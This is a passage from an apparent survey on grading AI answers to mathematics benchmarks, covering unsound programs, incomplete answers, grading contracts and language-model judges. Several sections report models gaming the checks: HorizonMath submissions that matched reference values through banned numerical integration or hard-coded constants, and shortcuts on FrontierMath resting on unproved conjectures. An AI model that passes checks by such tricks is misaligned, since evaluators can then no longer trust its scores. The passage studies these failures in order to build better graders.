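| Fixed text | (−1)ⁿ⁺¹/n² | Converges | Converges |
| Fixed text | (−1)ⁿ⁺¹ | Converges | Diverges |
| Integral from 0 | 1/2ⁿ | Converges | Converges |
| Integral from 0 | 1/n | Diverges | Diverges |
| Integral from 0 | 1/n² | Diverges | Converges |

A tester who tried only the divergent series 1/n would conclude that the integral program worked, because the error shows up only on a convergent series.

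A program can also fail on an altered problem even though its answer to the original was justified. In *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence*, Davis (2023) considers whether an object of complicated shape fits through a round hole. If the object is small enough, comparing widths settles the question, but a tight fit needs much harder geometry. A program that only compared widths would be justified in its answer for a small object but would fail if the problem were altered to make the fit tight. That failure would show that the program's method is limited, which is a milder fault than having no method.

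If the submitted function only returns a stored number, the tester can't alter its input and has to give the model an altered problem instead, then work out the new correct answer. Gao and colleagues did much the same on a large scale with GSM-Hard, but to test arithmetic with large numbers rather than to catch unsound programs. This kind of test measures whether the model can solve the new problem, so it gives only indirect evidence about how it solved the old one.

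### Finite searches and general claims

Suppose a question asks whether n² + n + 41 is odd for every whole number n from 0 upwards. A model writes a program that checks n = 0 to 39, finds only odd numbers and returns `True`. The answer is right, because n² + n equals n(n + 1), the product of two consecutive numbers, which is always even, and adding 41 makes it odd. If the question and the program test for prime numbers instead, the program still returns `True`, because all forty values are prime. But the answer is wrong, because at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. In both versions, the program checked only forty cases, so its result doesn't prove the claim for every n.

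A finite search proves an answer if it covers every case. For example, one MATH question in Drori and colleagues' test set asks how many four-digit numbers with digits adding up to 9 are divisible by 11. There are only 9,000 four-digit numbers, so a program that checks them all and finds none proves that the answer is 0.

Models sometimes rely on unproved patterns when they work on FrontierMath. Epoch AI had fourteen mathematicians examine 29 attempts by o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model released in early 2025. Thirteen attempts reached the right answer. In one, the model made a correct conjecture from informal reasoning and used the conjecture to get the answer without trying to prove it. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing" and found it in a substantial minority of the correct attempts.

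Stronger models have taken similar shortcuts. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved two problems written by the mathematician Jay Pantone, who judged the solutions valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. No model had yet solved another problem, whose author thought that models got it wrong because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. Checking against the answer key reveals such an assumption only when it leads to a wrong answer.

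### Decimals reported as exact values

A program can also compute a decimal that the model, or the person recording the result, treats as exact. One question in the supplement to Drori and colleagues' paper asks for the sum of the series 3/5 − 9/50 + 27/375 − …, which is exactly the natural logarithm of 8/5. The program adds up a finite number of terms, and the recorded answer is 0.47000362924573563. This is accurate to about 16 significant digits, the limit of ordinary floating-point arithmetic, but the program did not derive the logarithm. A grader with a numerical tolerance would accept the decimal, but one that required an exact expression would not.

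Another of their programs estimated a probability by drawing 100,000 random numbers. The recorded answer is 0.1, the exact value. A simulation of that size typically returns something like 0.0993 or 0.1008, and it returns exactly 0.1 only about once in 240 runs. Someone probably rounded the output to 0.1, which is easier to justify if one already knows the correct answer.

Rounding can also make a false statement look true. The number e raised to the power π√163 is not a whole number, but it falls short of one by less than a trillionth:

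262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

Python's standard floating-point numbers cannot store a fractional part for a number this large. A program that uses them to compute the number and checks whether the result is whole will therefore return `True`. Repeating the calculation with 40 digits reveals the error.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) gives the best measurement of how much this matters. Its benchmark, HorizonMath, has 113 problems, most of them unsolved. Many require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate. The model submits a Python function, and the grader compares its output with a reference value to as many as 20 decimal digits.

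One of the numbers in HorizonMath is an integral equal to about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro found a short formula for it using the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, and the formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits. A program that evaluated the integral numerically would pass the same comparison without finding a formula. HorizonMath therefore has a language model inspect the code for forbidden methods, such as numerical integration and hard-coded constants.

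That inspection lowered the scores greatly. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's current Codex coding tool, 50 of its submissions matched the reference numerically but broke the rules. It had one attempt per problem, so those submissions covered 44% of the benchmark, while the highest score any model achieved under the full rules was 11.5%. GPT-5.4 Pro had 43 such submissions and Claude Opus 4.6 had 13. These numbers depend on the inspecting model, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may miss subtle loopholes or reject legitimate formulas. They consider even a formula that passes both checks a strong conjecture until someone proves it.

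### When only the value matters

If a question asks only for a value, the method is arguably irrelevant. An engineer who needs an integral to six digits does not care how the program found it. Some answers can also be verified without knowing how they were found. One HorizonMath problem asks for three 10 × 10 grids, called mutually orthogonal Latin squares, that satisfy certain rules about how symbols repeat. Nobody knows whether three such grids exist. If a program returned them, a simple check of every row, column and pair of grids would prove that they do, even if the model had found them by luck.

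An answer that matches the key earns the mark, but the match alone says little about the model's ability. How much it reveals depends on how easily the model could have matched the key by accident. A model is very unlikely to produce 281,718,171,540 by chance, so one that returns it has almost certainly either done some relevant mathematics or seen the answer before. A correct choice between "converges" and "diverges" is much weaker evidence. Five of the calculus questions in Drori and colleagues' supplement ask whether a series converges, and in four of them it does. A program that always answered "converges" would score 80% on those five.

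People also use benchmark scores to predict how a model will do on other problems, and for that purpose the method matters a great deal. The fixed text is wrong for any divergent series, and the forty-case search is wrong whenever an exception lies outside its range. A grader that checks only values gives these programs the same mark as sound ones.

When a problem has no answer key, a passing check may be the only evidence that an answer is right, so it matters what the check covers. Epoch AI runs a collection of unsolved problems, each with a program that tests proposed solutions. If the program accepts a model's solution, Epoch AI notes this on the problem's page but adds the solution to the headline count only after a mathematician confirms it, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026).

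## Incomplete answers and answers in the wrong form

Suppose a question asks for the exact minimum value of x⁴ − 4x² + 1 and every real number x at which it occurs. The expression equals (x² − 2)² − 3. A square is never negative, so the minimum is −3. It occurs when x² = 2, which means x = √2 or x = −√2.

An answer is complete if it gives everything the question asks for, and it conforms if it does so in the form the question asks for. Equivalence of value requires only that whatever the answer gives equals the corresponding part of the key. The answer "−3" has the right value for the minimum but is incomplete because the question asks for more than the minimum. If a question asks for a fraction in lowest terms and the key is 1/4, the answer 2/8 is complete and has the right value but does not conform.

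A grader that judges algebraic equivalence perfectly can still miss an incomplete answer or one in the wrong form, because these faults depend on what the question asked. Most rule-based graders compare the response with the answer key without using the question.

### Missing parts

Suppose a function has a minimum of −3 at both √2 and −√2, but a response gives only √2. A grader that checks by substituting √2 into the function gets −3 and accepts the answer. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this the completeness blind spot. Substitution can confirm that a proposed solution works, but not that there are no others. A grader that compares the response with the full set of solutions in the key will detect that −√2 is missing.

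The prompt for *CoSineVerifier* (2025), a judge model for scientific questions, requires every part of an answer to match. *HARDMath* (2024), a benchmark of applied mathematics, gives partial credit for polynomial roots, in proportion to how many match. A model that always found one of two roots would score 50% under the *HARDMath* rule and 0% under the *CoSineVerifier* rule.

Partial credit can suggest more ability than a model has. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) split 354 problems into intermediate steps and tested six models. Each model solved every tested step separately but never the whole problem on 33–48% of the problems, even when the prompt supplied the answers to the steps. The range fell to 24–37% after they removed apparent grading errors. They had chosen problems on which one model showed this kind of gap, so the figures would probably be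 lower on an ordinary benchmark.

Substitution is even less informative when there are infinitely many solutions. The equation x + y + z = 1 describes a plane, but a response might give only the line (1, 0, 0) + a(1, −1, 0), where a is any number. Every point on that line satisfies the equation, so substitution doesn't reveal the missing solutions. In the 2010 sequel to *A Comparison of Equality in Computer Algebra and Correctness in Mathematical Pedagogy*, Bradford, Davenport and Sangwin supplement substitution by counting the independent directions in the answer, which must equal the number of unknowns minus the number of independent equations. Here that is 3 − 1 = 2, and the response has only one, so it fails.

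The integral of x² is x³/3 + C, where C can be any constant. Programs that mark students' work give different scores to an answer that leaves out the C. It gets no marks on STACK's *Int* page, half marks in Numbas' *recognise and apply a standard integral*, and full marks by default in Wolfram's *"CalculusResult" (Comparison Method)*. A grader that only subtracts the response from the answer key rejects this answer because C is left over. It also rejects a response that correctly includes C if the key omits it. A grader that compares derivatives accepts both versions. STACK's *Calculus answer tests* therefore include one test that compares derivatives and another that checks for the constant.

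A lower bound can be correct without being the minimum. The argument that gave −3 above also shows that x⁴ + 4x² + 1, which equals (x² + 2)² − 3, is never below −3. But this expression never reaches −3 for a real x, because x² + 2 cannot be zero. Its minimum is 1, at x = 0. A grader that compares values would therefore reject an answer of −3 here. For the original expression, a grader whose key contains only −3 accepts that answer even if the model never checked that the expression reaches −3. Leaving this out makes the answer incomplete if the question asks where the minimum occurs, and is otherwise a gap in the reasoning.

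A grader can overlook part of a multi-part question if the answer key contains only one part or the program reads only the last boxed answer. Prompts can also tell a judge to ignore something essential. The *CoSineVerifier* prompt says that all parts must match but that the domain, meaning the values for which a formula applies, does not matter. For the probability density e⁻ᵘ for u > 0, the domain is part of the answer, because without it the total probability would be infinite.

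### Several answers at once

A response might end with "the minimum is −3 or −4". A grader that searches the final line for the correct answer will accept this if either number is right. On the AIME, such a grader would give full marks to a response that listed every number from 0 to 999 on its final line. If the model boxes each guess separately, a grader that reads only the last box, like the one in *Entropy Regularization*, gives a verdict that depends on the order of the guesses.

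In their prompt, Luong and colleagues instruct the judge to reject a response with no clear, unambiguous final answer. The judge still needs to know the question, because "x = √2 or x = −√2" is the usual way to write a complete set of solutions, and a rule against the word "or" would reject it. Extra solutions also make an answer wrong. If a question asks where x⁴ − 4x² + 1 reaches its minimum, the derivative is zero at −√2, 0 and √2, but 0 is a local maximum, so a response that lists all three is wrong. A grader that only checks whether the right points are present would accept it.

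### Decimals for exact values

*CoSineVerifier* accepts 2.909 for 32/11 because its prompt allows rounding to two decimal places. The grader in *Entropy Regularization* would reject 2.909, which is off by about 0.00009, but would accept 2.909091. Both graders apply a fixed tolerance, whether or not the question asked for an exact value.

As in HorizonMath, a decimal answer can hide a model's failure to find a formula. *INTEGRALBENCH* (2025), a set of definite integrals, requires both a formula and a number. In one response, the model gave an accurate number but said that no simple formula existed, although one was known. A grader that checked only the number would have accepted this response.

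Mathematical form is also different from file format. In another *INTEGRALBENCH* response, the model correctly found π⁴/16 but made a mistake in the JSON, the data format the grading program reads, so the program could not grade it.

### Repeating the question as the answer

Suppose a model is asked to evaluate the integral of x² from 0 to 1. The key is 1/3, but the model boxes the integral it was given. A symbolic grader that can parse integrals subtracts the key from this answer and uses SymPy to simplify the difference. SymPy evaluates the integral as 1/3 while simplifying, so the difference is zero and the grader accepts the response.

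The integral does equal 1/3, so the grader's algebra is correct, but the grader has done the integration for the model. In any question of the form "evaluate this expression", the expression equals the right answer. A grader that could evaluate every expression and tested only for equality would therefore accept the question itself as an answer, and a model that copied every question would score 100% on such questions.

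Teachers met this problem long before language models. Bradford, Davenport and Sangwin (2009), in *A Comparison of Equality in Computer Algebra and Correctness in Mathematical Pedagogy*, consider a question that asks for the derivative of sin²(2x). Their proposed scheme gives these marks:

| Student's answer | Equal to the key? | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sin 2x cos 2x | Yes | 1 |
| 2 × 2 sin 2x cos 2x | Yes | 0.8 |
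| The derivative of sin²(2x), not worked out | Yes | 0 |
| 2 sin 2x cos 2x | No | 0 |

The scheme grades an answer by the rules the grader has to apply to turn it into the key. Students lose no marks for "underlying" rules, such as a + b = b + a. They lose a few marks for "venial" rules, which cover tidying up they should have done themselves, such as multiplying 2 by 2. "Fatal" rules are the ones the exercise is meant to test. In an exercise on differentiation, for example, a student has not answered the question if the grader still has to differentiate the response to reach the key.

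For the integral, an answer fails if the grader has to integrate to simplify it. This catches more than exact copies of the question. A model could rewrite the integral of x² as half the integral of 2x², which no longer matches the text of the question, but the grader would still have to integrate to get 1/3. Similarly, the Wolfram comparison method doesn't count two expressions as equivalent if they differ by a calculus operation. It accepts sec² x and 1/cos² x as the derivative of tan x, but rejects the unevaluated derivative. Wolfram recommends "holding" the answer, which stops the software from evaluating it before the comparison.

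Whether an answer can leave an operation unevaluated depends on the question. If a problem asks for the volume of a solid as an integral, an unevaluated integral is the right answer. In *What is an Answer?*, Wilf (1982) looked at this problem in combinatorics, where questions often ask how many objects of some kind exist for each n. A formula that adds 1 for every object in the set answers all such questions, but Wilf dismissed it as a restatement of the question. He proposed calling a formula an effective answer if, as n grows, the work needed to use it becomes negligible relative to the work of listing the objects and counting them. By this test, a formula could stop being an effective answer if someone found a faster way to list the objects, even though its values would not change.

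### Instructions that Codex ignored

Davis found two answers in the 2022 study of Codex that did not follow the question's instructions. One question asked for a description of the graph of 10 − √(x² + y²), and the program returned a three-dimensional plot. Davis expected a description in words, such as a circular cone with its tip at (0, 0, 10), opening downwards. Drawing the plot is trivial with software and does not show that the system recognised the shape.

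The other question asked for the derivative of (x² − 1)/(2x − 3) "using the definition of a derivative". This means dividing the change in the function between x and x + h by h, then finding the limit as h approaches zero. The program instead used SymPy's built-in differentiation function.

The plot is an answer in the wrong form, so a grader could catch it by checking for text. The derivative is harder to catch because both methods give the same expression, (2x² − 6x + 2)/(2x − 3)². Only a grader that looks at the working or the program can tell which method the model used.

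### The case for grading only the value

Many benchmark designers would consider such instructions irrelevant. A teacher asks for the limit definition so that students learn it, but a benchmark score may be meant to show only whether the model found the right value. In their prompt, Luong and colleagues tell the judge not to grade the steps and to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. *ASyMOB* (2025), a benchmark of symbolic calculation, is designed to accept any correct symbolic form.

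Strict rules about form can also be unfair. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a question asked for a "vector parametric equation" of a line. The key was x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t, and the model gave only the three expressions in t. A rule-based grader rejected the response, and a judge accepted it. The key was not a vector equation itself, so a strict examiner could not fairly reject the response for not being one.

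This is a good argument for tolerating differences in form, as long as the score is meant to measure only whether the model found the right value. It is a weaker argument for accepting incomplete answers. Under the same prompt from Luong and colleagues, incomplete answers count as incorrect, and if the answer is the set of all solutions, a set with one missing has a different value. The argument also doesn't justify accepting a response that just repeats the question, because the model hasn't found a value.

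### PrincipiaBench and structured answers

Completeness matters more when the answer is a structured object. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* introduced PrincipiaBench, whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. The researchers excluded problems that ask several questions, partly to avoid deciding how much credit to give for answering only some of them. They also removed 128 of the remaining 2,286 problems because the grader's verdicts on them varied too much. This left 2,158, although the paper gives the total as 2,558 elsewhere. These exclusions make grading more reliable, but they mean the benchmark does not test whether a model can answer every part of a longer question.

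The researchers chose OpenAI's o3 as the judge and tested that choice on cases where it disagreed with Math-Verify. They sampled 100 answers that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. Two people labelled each answer as equivalent to the key or not, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both gave the same verdict. Of these, 75 were equivalent and 93 were not. The published precision and recall imply these error counts:

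| Grader | Wrong answers accepted, out of 93 | Correct answers rejected, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 88 | 70 |
| CompassVerifier, 3B | 5 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 5 |
| o3 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 6 |

In a test containing only responses on which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed, Math-Verify matched the human labels 5.95% of the time and o3 matched them 94.05% of the time. These figures don't measure error rates on ordinary responses, where the two graders may agree much more often. The test also leaves out answers that both graders wrongly accepted.

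Even so, the test shows that rule-based graders can be lenient with structured answers. Of the 93 answers that Math-Verify accepted and o3 rejected, 88 were wrong. The labels covered only equivalence, so the test does not measure how well any of these graders enforces a requested form.

### Writing a grading contract

A grading contract is a short specification, written in advance and stored with each problem, that lists the parts a response must contain and the forms each part may take. Without one, each grader has to work out the requirements for itself. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), another judge model for scientific answers, has a prompt that tells it to identify strict requirements, such as order and completeness, when it compares a response with the key, so it might apply different requirements to two responses to the same problem.

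For the minimum of x⁴ − 4x² + 1, the contract could be:

1. Required parts: the minimum value, and the complete set of points where it occurs.
2. Key: −3, and the set containing −√2 and √2.
3. Comparison: exact equality for the value, and equality of sets for the points, in any order.
4. Allowed forms: whole numbers, fractions and roots, with ±√2 standing for both points. Decimal approximations and unevaluated expressions such as "the minimum of the function" do not count.
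5. Final answer: one answer only, with no alternatives.

These are the verdicts it would give:

| Response | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| −3, at x = ±√2 | Accept | Complete and in an allowed form |
| −3 | Reject | Does not give the points |
| −3, at x = √2 | Reject | One point is missing |
| −3, at x = 0 and x = ±√2 | Reject | The value at 0 is 1, not −3 |
| −3, at x = ±1.414 | Reject | The question asks for exact values |
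| −3, wherever the function is smallest | Reject | Repeats part of the question |

Each requirement may need its own test. STACK's *Answer tests* describes separate tests for algebraic equivalence, factored form, lowest terms, significant figures and units. Tests of form should use the answer as the model wrote it. If software turns 2/8 into 1/4 when it reads the answer, every fraction will pass as being in lowest terms. According to STACK, processing can also delete the trailing zeros needed to count decimal places.

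The contract has to define "factored" precisely. Bradford and colleagues point out that if it means only "written as a product", a student can factor x² − 1 as 1 × (x² − 1). Ruling out trivial factors is not always enough. The polynomial x⁸ + 16x⁴ + 48 equals (x⁴ + 4)(x⁴ + 12), but x⁴ + 4 factors further into (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2). The contract should also specify whether a partial factorization is acceptable.

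A contract should also allow for harmless differences. In STACK's *Authoring quick start 3*, a plain equivalence test rejects an integral ending in "+ C" because the key ends in "+ c". The contract should enforce only what the question or prompt states, since the model isn't given the author's unstated preferences, such as fractions over decimals.

Before using a contract, its author can test it on deliberately bad answers: the question repeated back, the key with one part removed, the key with a wrong alternative added, and a rounded decimal. The grader can also record wrong values, missing parts and wrong forms separately, so anyone who cares only about the value can recalculate the score without the penalties for form.

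## Language models as judges of final answers

The answer key for one olympiad problem in the Omni-MATH benchmark is the sum, for i from 1 to n, of the smaller of n + 1 − i and 2i − 1. GPT-5 answered with n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. For n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 also rounds up to 7. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) reports that two mathematicians, with help from several language models, confirmed that the two expressions agree for every n. A judge model can at least try to prove this, whereas string rules cannot, and a computer algebra system would have to simplify a sum with an unspecified number of terms.

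Hard benchmarks contain more answers of this kind, which is the main reason their designers have turned from rules to judges. Judges also do better than rules on simpler answers. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on 2,000 labelled responses, half of them correct. Math-Verify gave the right verdict on 83.6% of numerical answers and 72.0% of expressions, while Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model prompted to act as judge, scored 97.6% and 94.0%.

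### The parts of a judge prompt

Another Omni-MATH problem asks for the height of a conical flask. The key is 1/2 + √93/6 and GPT-5's answer was (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number. A prompt that asks a judge to compare them usually has five parts:

1. The question. What counts as equivalent can depend on it, as with 45° and π/4. Huang and colleagues nevertheless left it out when they tested small untrained judges, to discourage them from overthinking. They put it back for judges trained for the task.
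2. The reference answer. When Yan and colleagues removed the key from the prompt, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. All but the smallest of the twelve models they tested this way lost at least five points.
3. The response, either whole or cut down to the final answer. A judge that sees the whole response can find an answer the model forgot to box, but it may have to read thousands of words of working to do so.
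4. The instruction. One prompt from Huang and colleagues asks the judge to explain step by step whether the two answers mean the same, and adds that it need not answer the question itself. Ballon and colleagues instructed their judge to treat the key as correct.
5. The verdict format. Huang and colleagues asked for a boxed 1 or 0. Ballon and colleagues asked for a structured record with the extracted answer, the reasoning and the verdict, which makes it easier to see later why the judge went wrong.

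The last part matters because a program has to read the verdict. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), whose *VerifyBench* is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name above, tried limiting judges to eight tokens, roughly a few words. Models that reason before they answer, such as the Qwen3 series, ran out of space and gave no valid verdicts.

A judge's error rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the same judges with two prompts on the hard part of Yan and colleagues' benchmark. When the researchers switched from their own prompt to the benchmark's, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell by about 15 points, and two families of trained judges stopped producing usable verdicts.

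### Prompted judges and trained judges

A prompted judge is a general model that gets its instructions only from the prompt, while a trained judge has also learned from responses labeled with the correct verdicts. Trained judges are often small, so they can grade thousands of responses with little compute.

CompassVerifier shows how such training works. Liu and colleagues collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models. They discarded those on which three small judges agreed, since these would add little to the training, and had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, judge the rest under several different prompts. Responses that got the same verdict each time became training data. Human annotators labelled the others, and most of the useful ones went into a test set. The researchers then added two kinds of artificial example: correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms, and imitations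 of errors that experts had found in judges' verdicts. Together, these additions raised the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 84.0% to 87.5%.

On the mathematics part of that test set, the largest CompassVerifier scored 84.1%, compared with 66.6% for GPT-4.1 and 63.9% for GPT-4o. Even the smallest version, with 3 billion parameters, scored 76.3%. The comparison somewhat favored CompassVerifier, because its training and test data came from the same process and the general models had to give a verdict without reasoning first. But CompassVerifier also led on Yan and colleagues' hard set, scoring 89.7% to DeepSeek-V3's 81.8%.

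Li and colleagues found a smaller gap between trained judges and general models. In mathematics, their best trained judge, from the xVerify family, got about 83% of verdicts right, while Qwen3-14B, a general model, got 85.4% when allowed to reason. All the judges used the xVerify prompt, which if anything should have favoured the trained model.

### Hybrids

A hybrid consults a judge only about the responses that a rule rejects. Suppose the rule has recall r and false-positive rate f. On the responses that the rule rejects, suppose the judge accepts a share s of the correct ones and a share g of the wrong ones. Then:

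hybrid recall = r + (1 − r) × s

hybrid false-positive rate = f + (1 − f) × g

Neither figure can be lower than the rule's own, so the hybrid gains recall and usually pays for it with extra false positives.

How much this helps depends on the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured a judge on MATH-500 alongside the rule that rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judge rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The table combines the two graders, assuming for simplicity that the judge has the same error rates on the responses the rule rejects, and shows the scores two hypothetical models would get.

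| Grader | Recall | False-positive rate | Score at 40% true accuracy | Score at 80% true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 89.6% | 0% | 35.8% | 71.7% |
| Judge | 83.8% | 33.6% | 53.7% | 73.8% |
| Hybrid | 98.3% | 33.6% | 59.5% | 85.4% |

The hybrid recovers nearly all the correct answers that the rule missed, but it has the same false-positive rate as the judge because the rule passes every wrong answer to the judge. It inflates both scores the most of the three graders.

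In practice the judge's job is harder than this assumes, because the correct answers left over are in awkward forms. Huang and colleagues tested judges on these leftover answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a general reasoning model, recognised only 59% of the correct ones on average, and the best of the trained judges recognised 86%.

Adding a good judge still improved the whole system. On Skywork-OR1, adding the best trained judge to Math-Verify raised recall from 87.7% to 97.6% and the accepted-error share from 1.2% to 2.0%. A small general judge with 1.5 billion parameters was not worth adding, because it raised recall only to 90.3% and the accepted-error share to 4.6%.

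Li and colleagues recommend instead that a permissive general judge filter the responses first and a trained judge then check those it accepts, so a response must pass both. If the judges' errors are independent, their recalls and false-positive rates each multiply. Two judges that each have 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would together have 81% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. This suits evaluators who are more concerned about inflated scores than about correct answers being rejected.

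### Which way judges err

The judge that Cai and colleagues measured was lenient, accepting wrong responses at twice the rate at which it rejected correct ones. By the formula, these two effects cancel at a true accuracy of about 67%, so the judge overstates the scores of models below that accuracy and understates those of models above it. A model that truly solved 90% of MATH-500 would score only 78.8%.

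Nor is a rate of 33.6% typical of judges in general. The judge that Luong and colleagues checked accepted only 0.4% of wrong answers.

Li and colleagues describe trained judges as strict and general judges as inclusive. Their published percentages for mathematics fit a set of 999 responses, 362 of them correct, so we can calculate the false-positive rates. The trained judge xVerify-8B accepted 56% of correct answers and about 4% of wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, accepted 92% of correct answers and about 30% of wrong ones.

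That contrast is uncertain. When Li and colleagues let the judges write longer replies, they reported a recall of 47.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, which would make it one of the strictest judges. Yet its accuracy hardly changed, and they say it gives only a verdict in both settings, so one of the two recall figures may be a mistake. Training a judge also does not guarantee strictness. The judge from Ma and colleagues' *General-Reasoner*, which was the best in Huang and colleagues' test, had an implied false-positive rate of about 42% in Li and colleagues' test, perhaps because it was using another judge's prompt.

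The hard version of Yan and colleagues' benchmark provides little evidence of how often judges err on ordinary responses, although it is often taken as a sign of their unreliability. It consists of 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two, so by construction two or three of them were mistaken on every item. No prompted judge got more than 73% of its verdicts right on this set. Of the 1,000 responses, 709 were wrong, which means that the judges who accepted a disputed response were usually mistaken. This hints at leniency, but how strongly depends on how many of the 1.45 million responses in the original pool were wrong.

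A grader that rejected every answer in this set would have scored 70.9%, about as well as the best judges. That also helps explain why Math-Verify, which applies strict rules, beat every prompted judge on the hard numerical answers and expressions.

Other results suggest that model graders can be too strict. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o graded answers to their mathematics problems with 63.9% accuracy but an F1 score of only 34.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when a grader rejects many correct answers. If correct responses were about as common in mathematics as in the whole test set, these figures imply that GPT-4o accepted only about a quarter of the correct answers and one in seven of the wrong ones.

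AceMath-7B-RM, a model built to score mathematical solutions, is the clearest counterexample to general leniency. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which it accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong responses were artificially corrupted solutions, which may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes, but this does not affect the rejection rate for correct responses.

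### Two judges on Omni-MATH-2

Omni-MATH came with its own judge, Omni-Judge, a small open model trained to compare responses with the answer key. To make Omni-MATH-2, Ballon and colleagues corrected the problem statements and set aside problems unsuited to exact-answer grading, which left 4,181 problems. Five models answered them, and both Omni-Judge and the newer GPT-5 mini graded every answer.

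| Model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −6.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −4.4 |

With Omni-Judge as the judge, Kimi K2 Thinking comes first, more than three points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which are tied. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, Gemini 3 Pro leads by three points. The answers are the same in both columns, so the change in ranking is due entirely to the judge.

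To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. In 14 cases the benchmark was at fault, usually because its answer key was wrong or incomplete. Leaving those out, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of 84 disagreements (96.4%), and GPT-5 mini in the other three. Omni-Judge usually erred in judging whether answers were equivalent. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 for the flask because the key wrote this as the sum of two fractions.

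The 96.4% is a share of disagreements, not an error rate for all answers. It also doesn't show whether Omni-Judge was too strict or too lenient, but Omni-Judge gave four of the five models lower scores than GPT-5 mini did, so on balance it was too strict.

Omni-Judge also made many errors in the other direction. It marked about 44 fewer of GPT-5's answers correct than GPT-5 mini did. Since the two judges disagreed on 338 answers, Omni-Judge must have rejected about 191 that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. The rejections are about 5% of the answers GPT-5 mini considered correct, and the acceptances are about 23% of those it considered wrong. Some of the acceptances were justified, because GPT-5 mini had rejected those answers by following an incomplete answer key. Omni-Judge still seems to have had a much higher error rate on GPT-5's wrong answers than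 on its correct ones, and it lowered the score only because GPT-5 got so few answers wrong.

The results by difficulty are consistent with this. On the hardest quarter of the problems, where wrong answers should be more common, Omni-Judge gave higher scores than the judge GPT-5 mini did, by 2.3 points for GPT-5 and 3.9 for Kimi K2 Thinking. On the easiest quarter, it gave both models lower scores than GPT-5 mini did. But its scores for Gemini were 3.3 points too low on the easiest quarter and 12.0 points too low on the hardest. Omni-Judge's errors evidently depended on the model as well as the problem, so no single correction would fix its ranking.

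The audit covered only GPT-5's answers and only cases where the judges disagreed, so it would have missed any mistakes the judges shared. Ballon and colleagues do not claim that GPT-5 mini is always right. GPT-5 dropped from second place to third when GPT-5 mini did the grading, which suggests that GPT-5 mini did not favour the larger model.

### Why judges accept wrong answers

One proposed cause is that judges defer to fluent text. Experts who reviewed 5,000 verdicts for Liu and colleagues found that judges repeatedly gave too little penalty for conceptual errors in well-written responses. General models such as GPT-4o were also poor at noticing that a response had broken off or begun repeating itself. However, when Li and colleagues hid the working from the trained judge xVerify-9B and showed it only the boxed answer, its accuracy across four subjects was slightly lower, at 89.1% compared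 with 91.0% for the full response. Seeing the working could still have led it to accept more wrong answers, even though its overall accuracy was higher. A cleaner test would attach the same wrong answer to polished and to clumsy working, and compare how often judges accept each.

Some judges also accept responses with no mathematical content at all, as Huang and colleagues found, and fluency cannot explain that.

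Another explanation is that a judge solves the problem itself instead of comparing the response with the key. It may then repeat the model's mistake and treat the agreement as confirmation. The evidence suggests that when a key is available, solving the problem again causes more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances. Huang and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as a judge and found that it often overthought simple comparisons. Used on its own, it recognised only 72% to 78% of correct answers, but at least 94.8% of the answers it accepted were correct.

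Without a key, the judge must solve the problem itself, and the risk of misgrading is much greater. The keyless grader that missed most wrong responses from stronger models also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter, according to Gupta and Joshi. It therefore often rejected correct answers that it could not reproduce.

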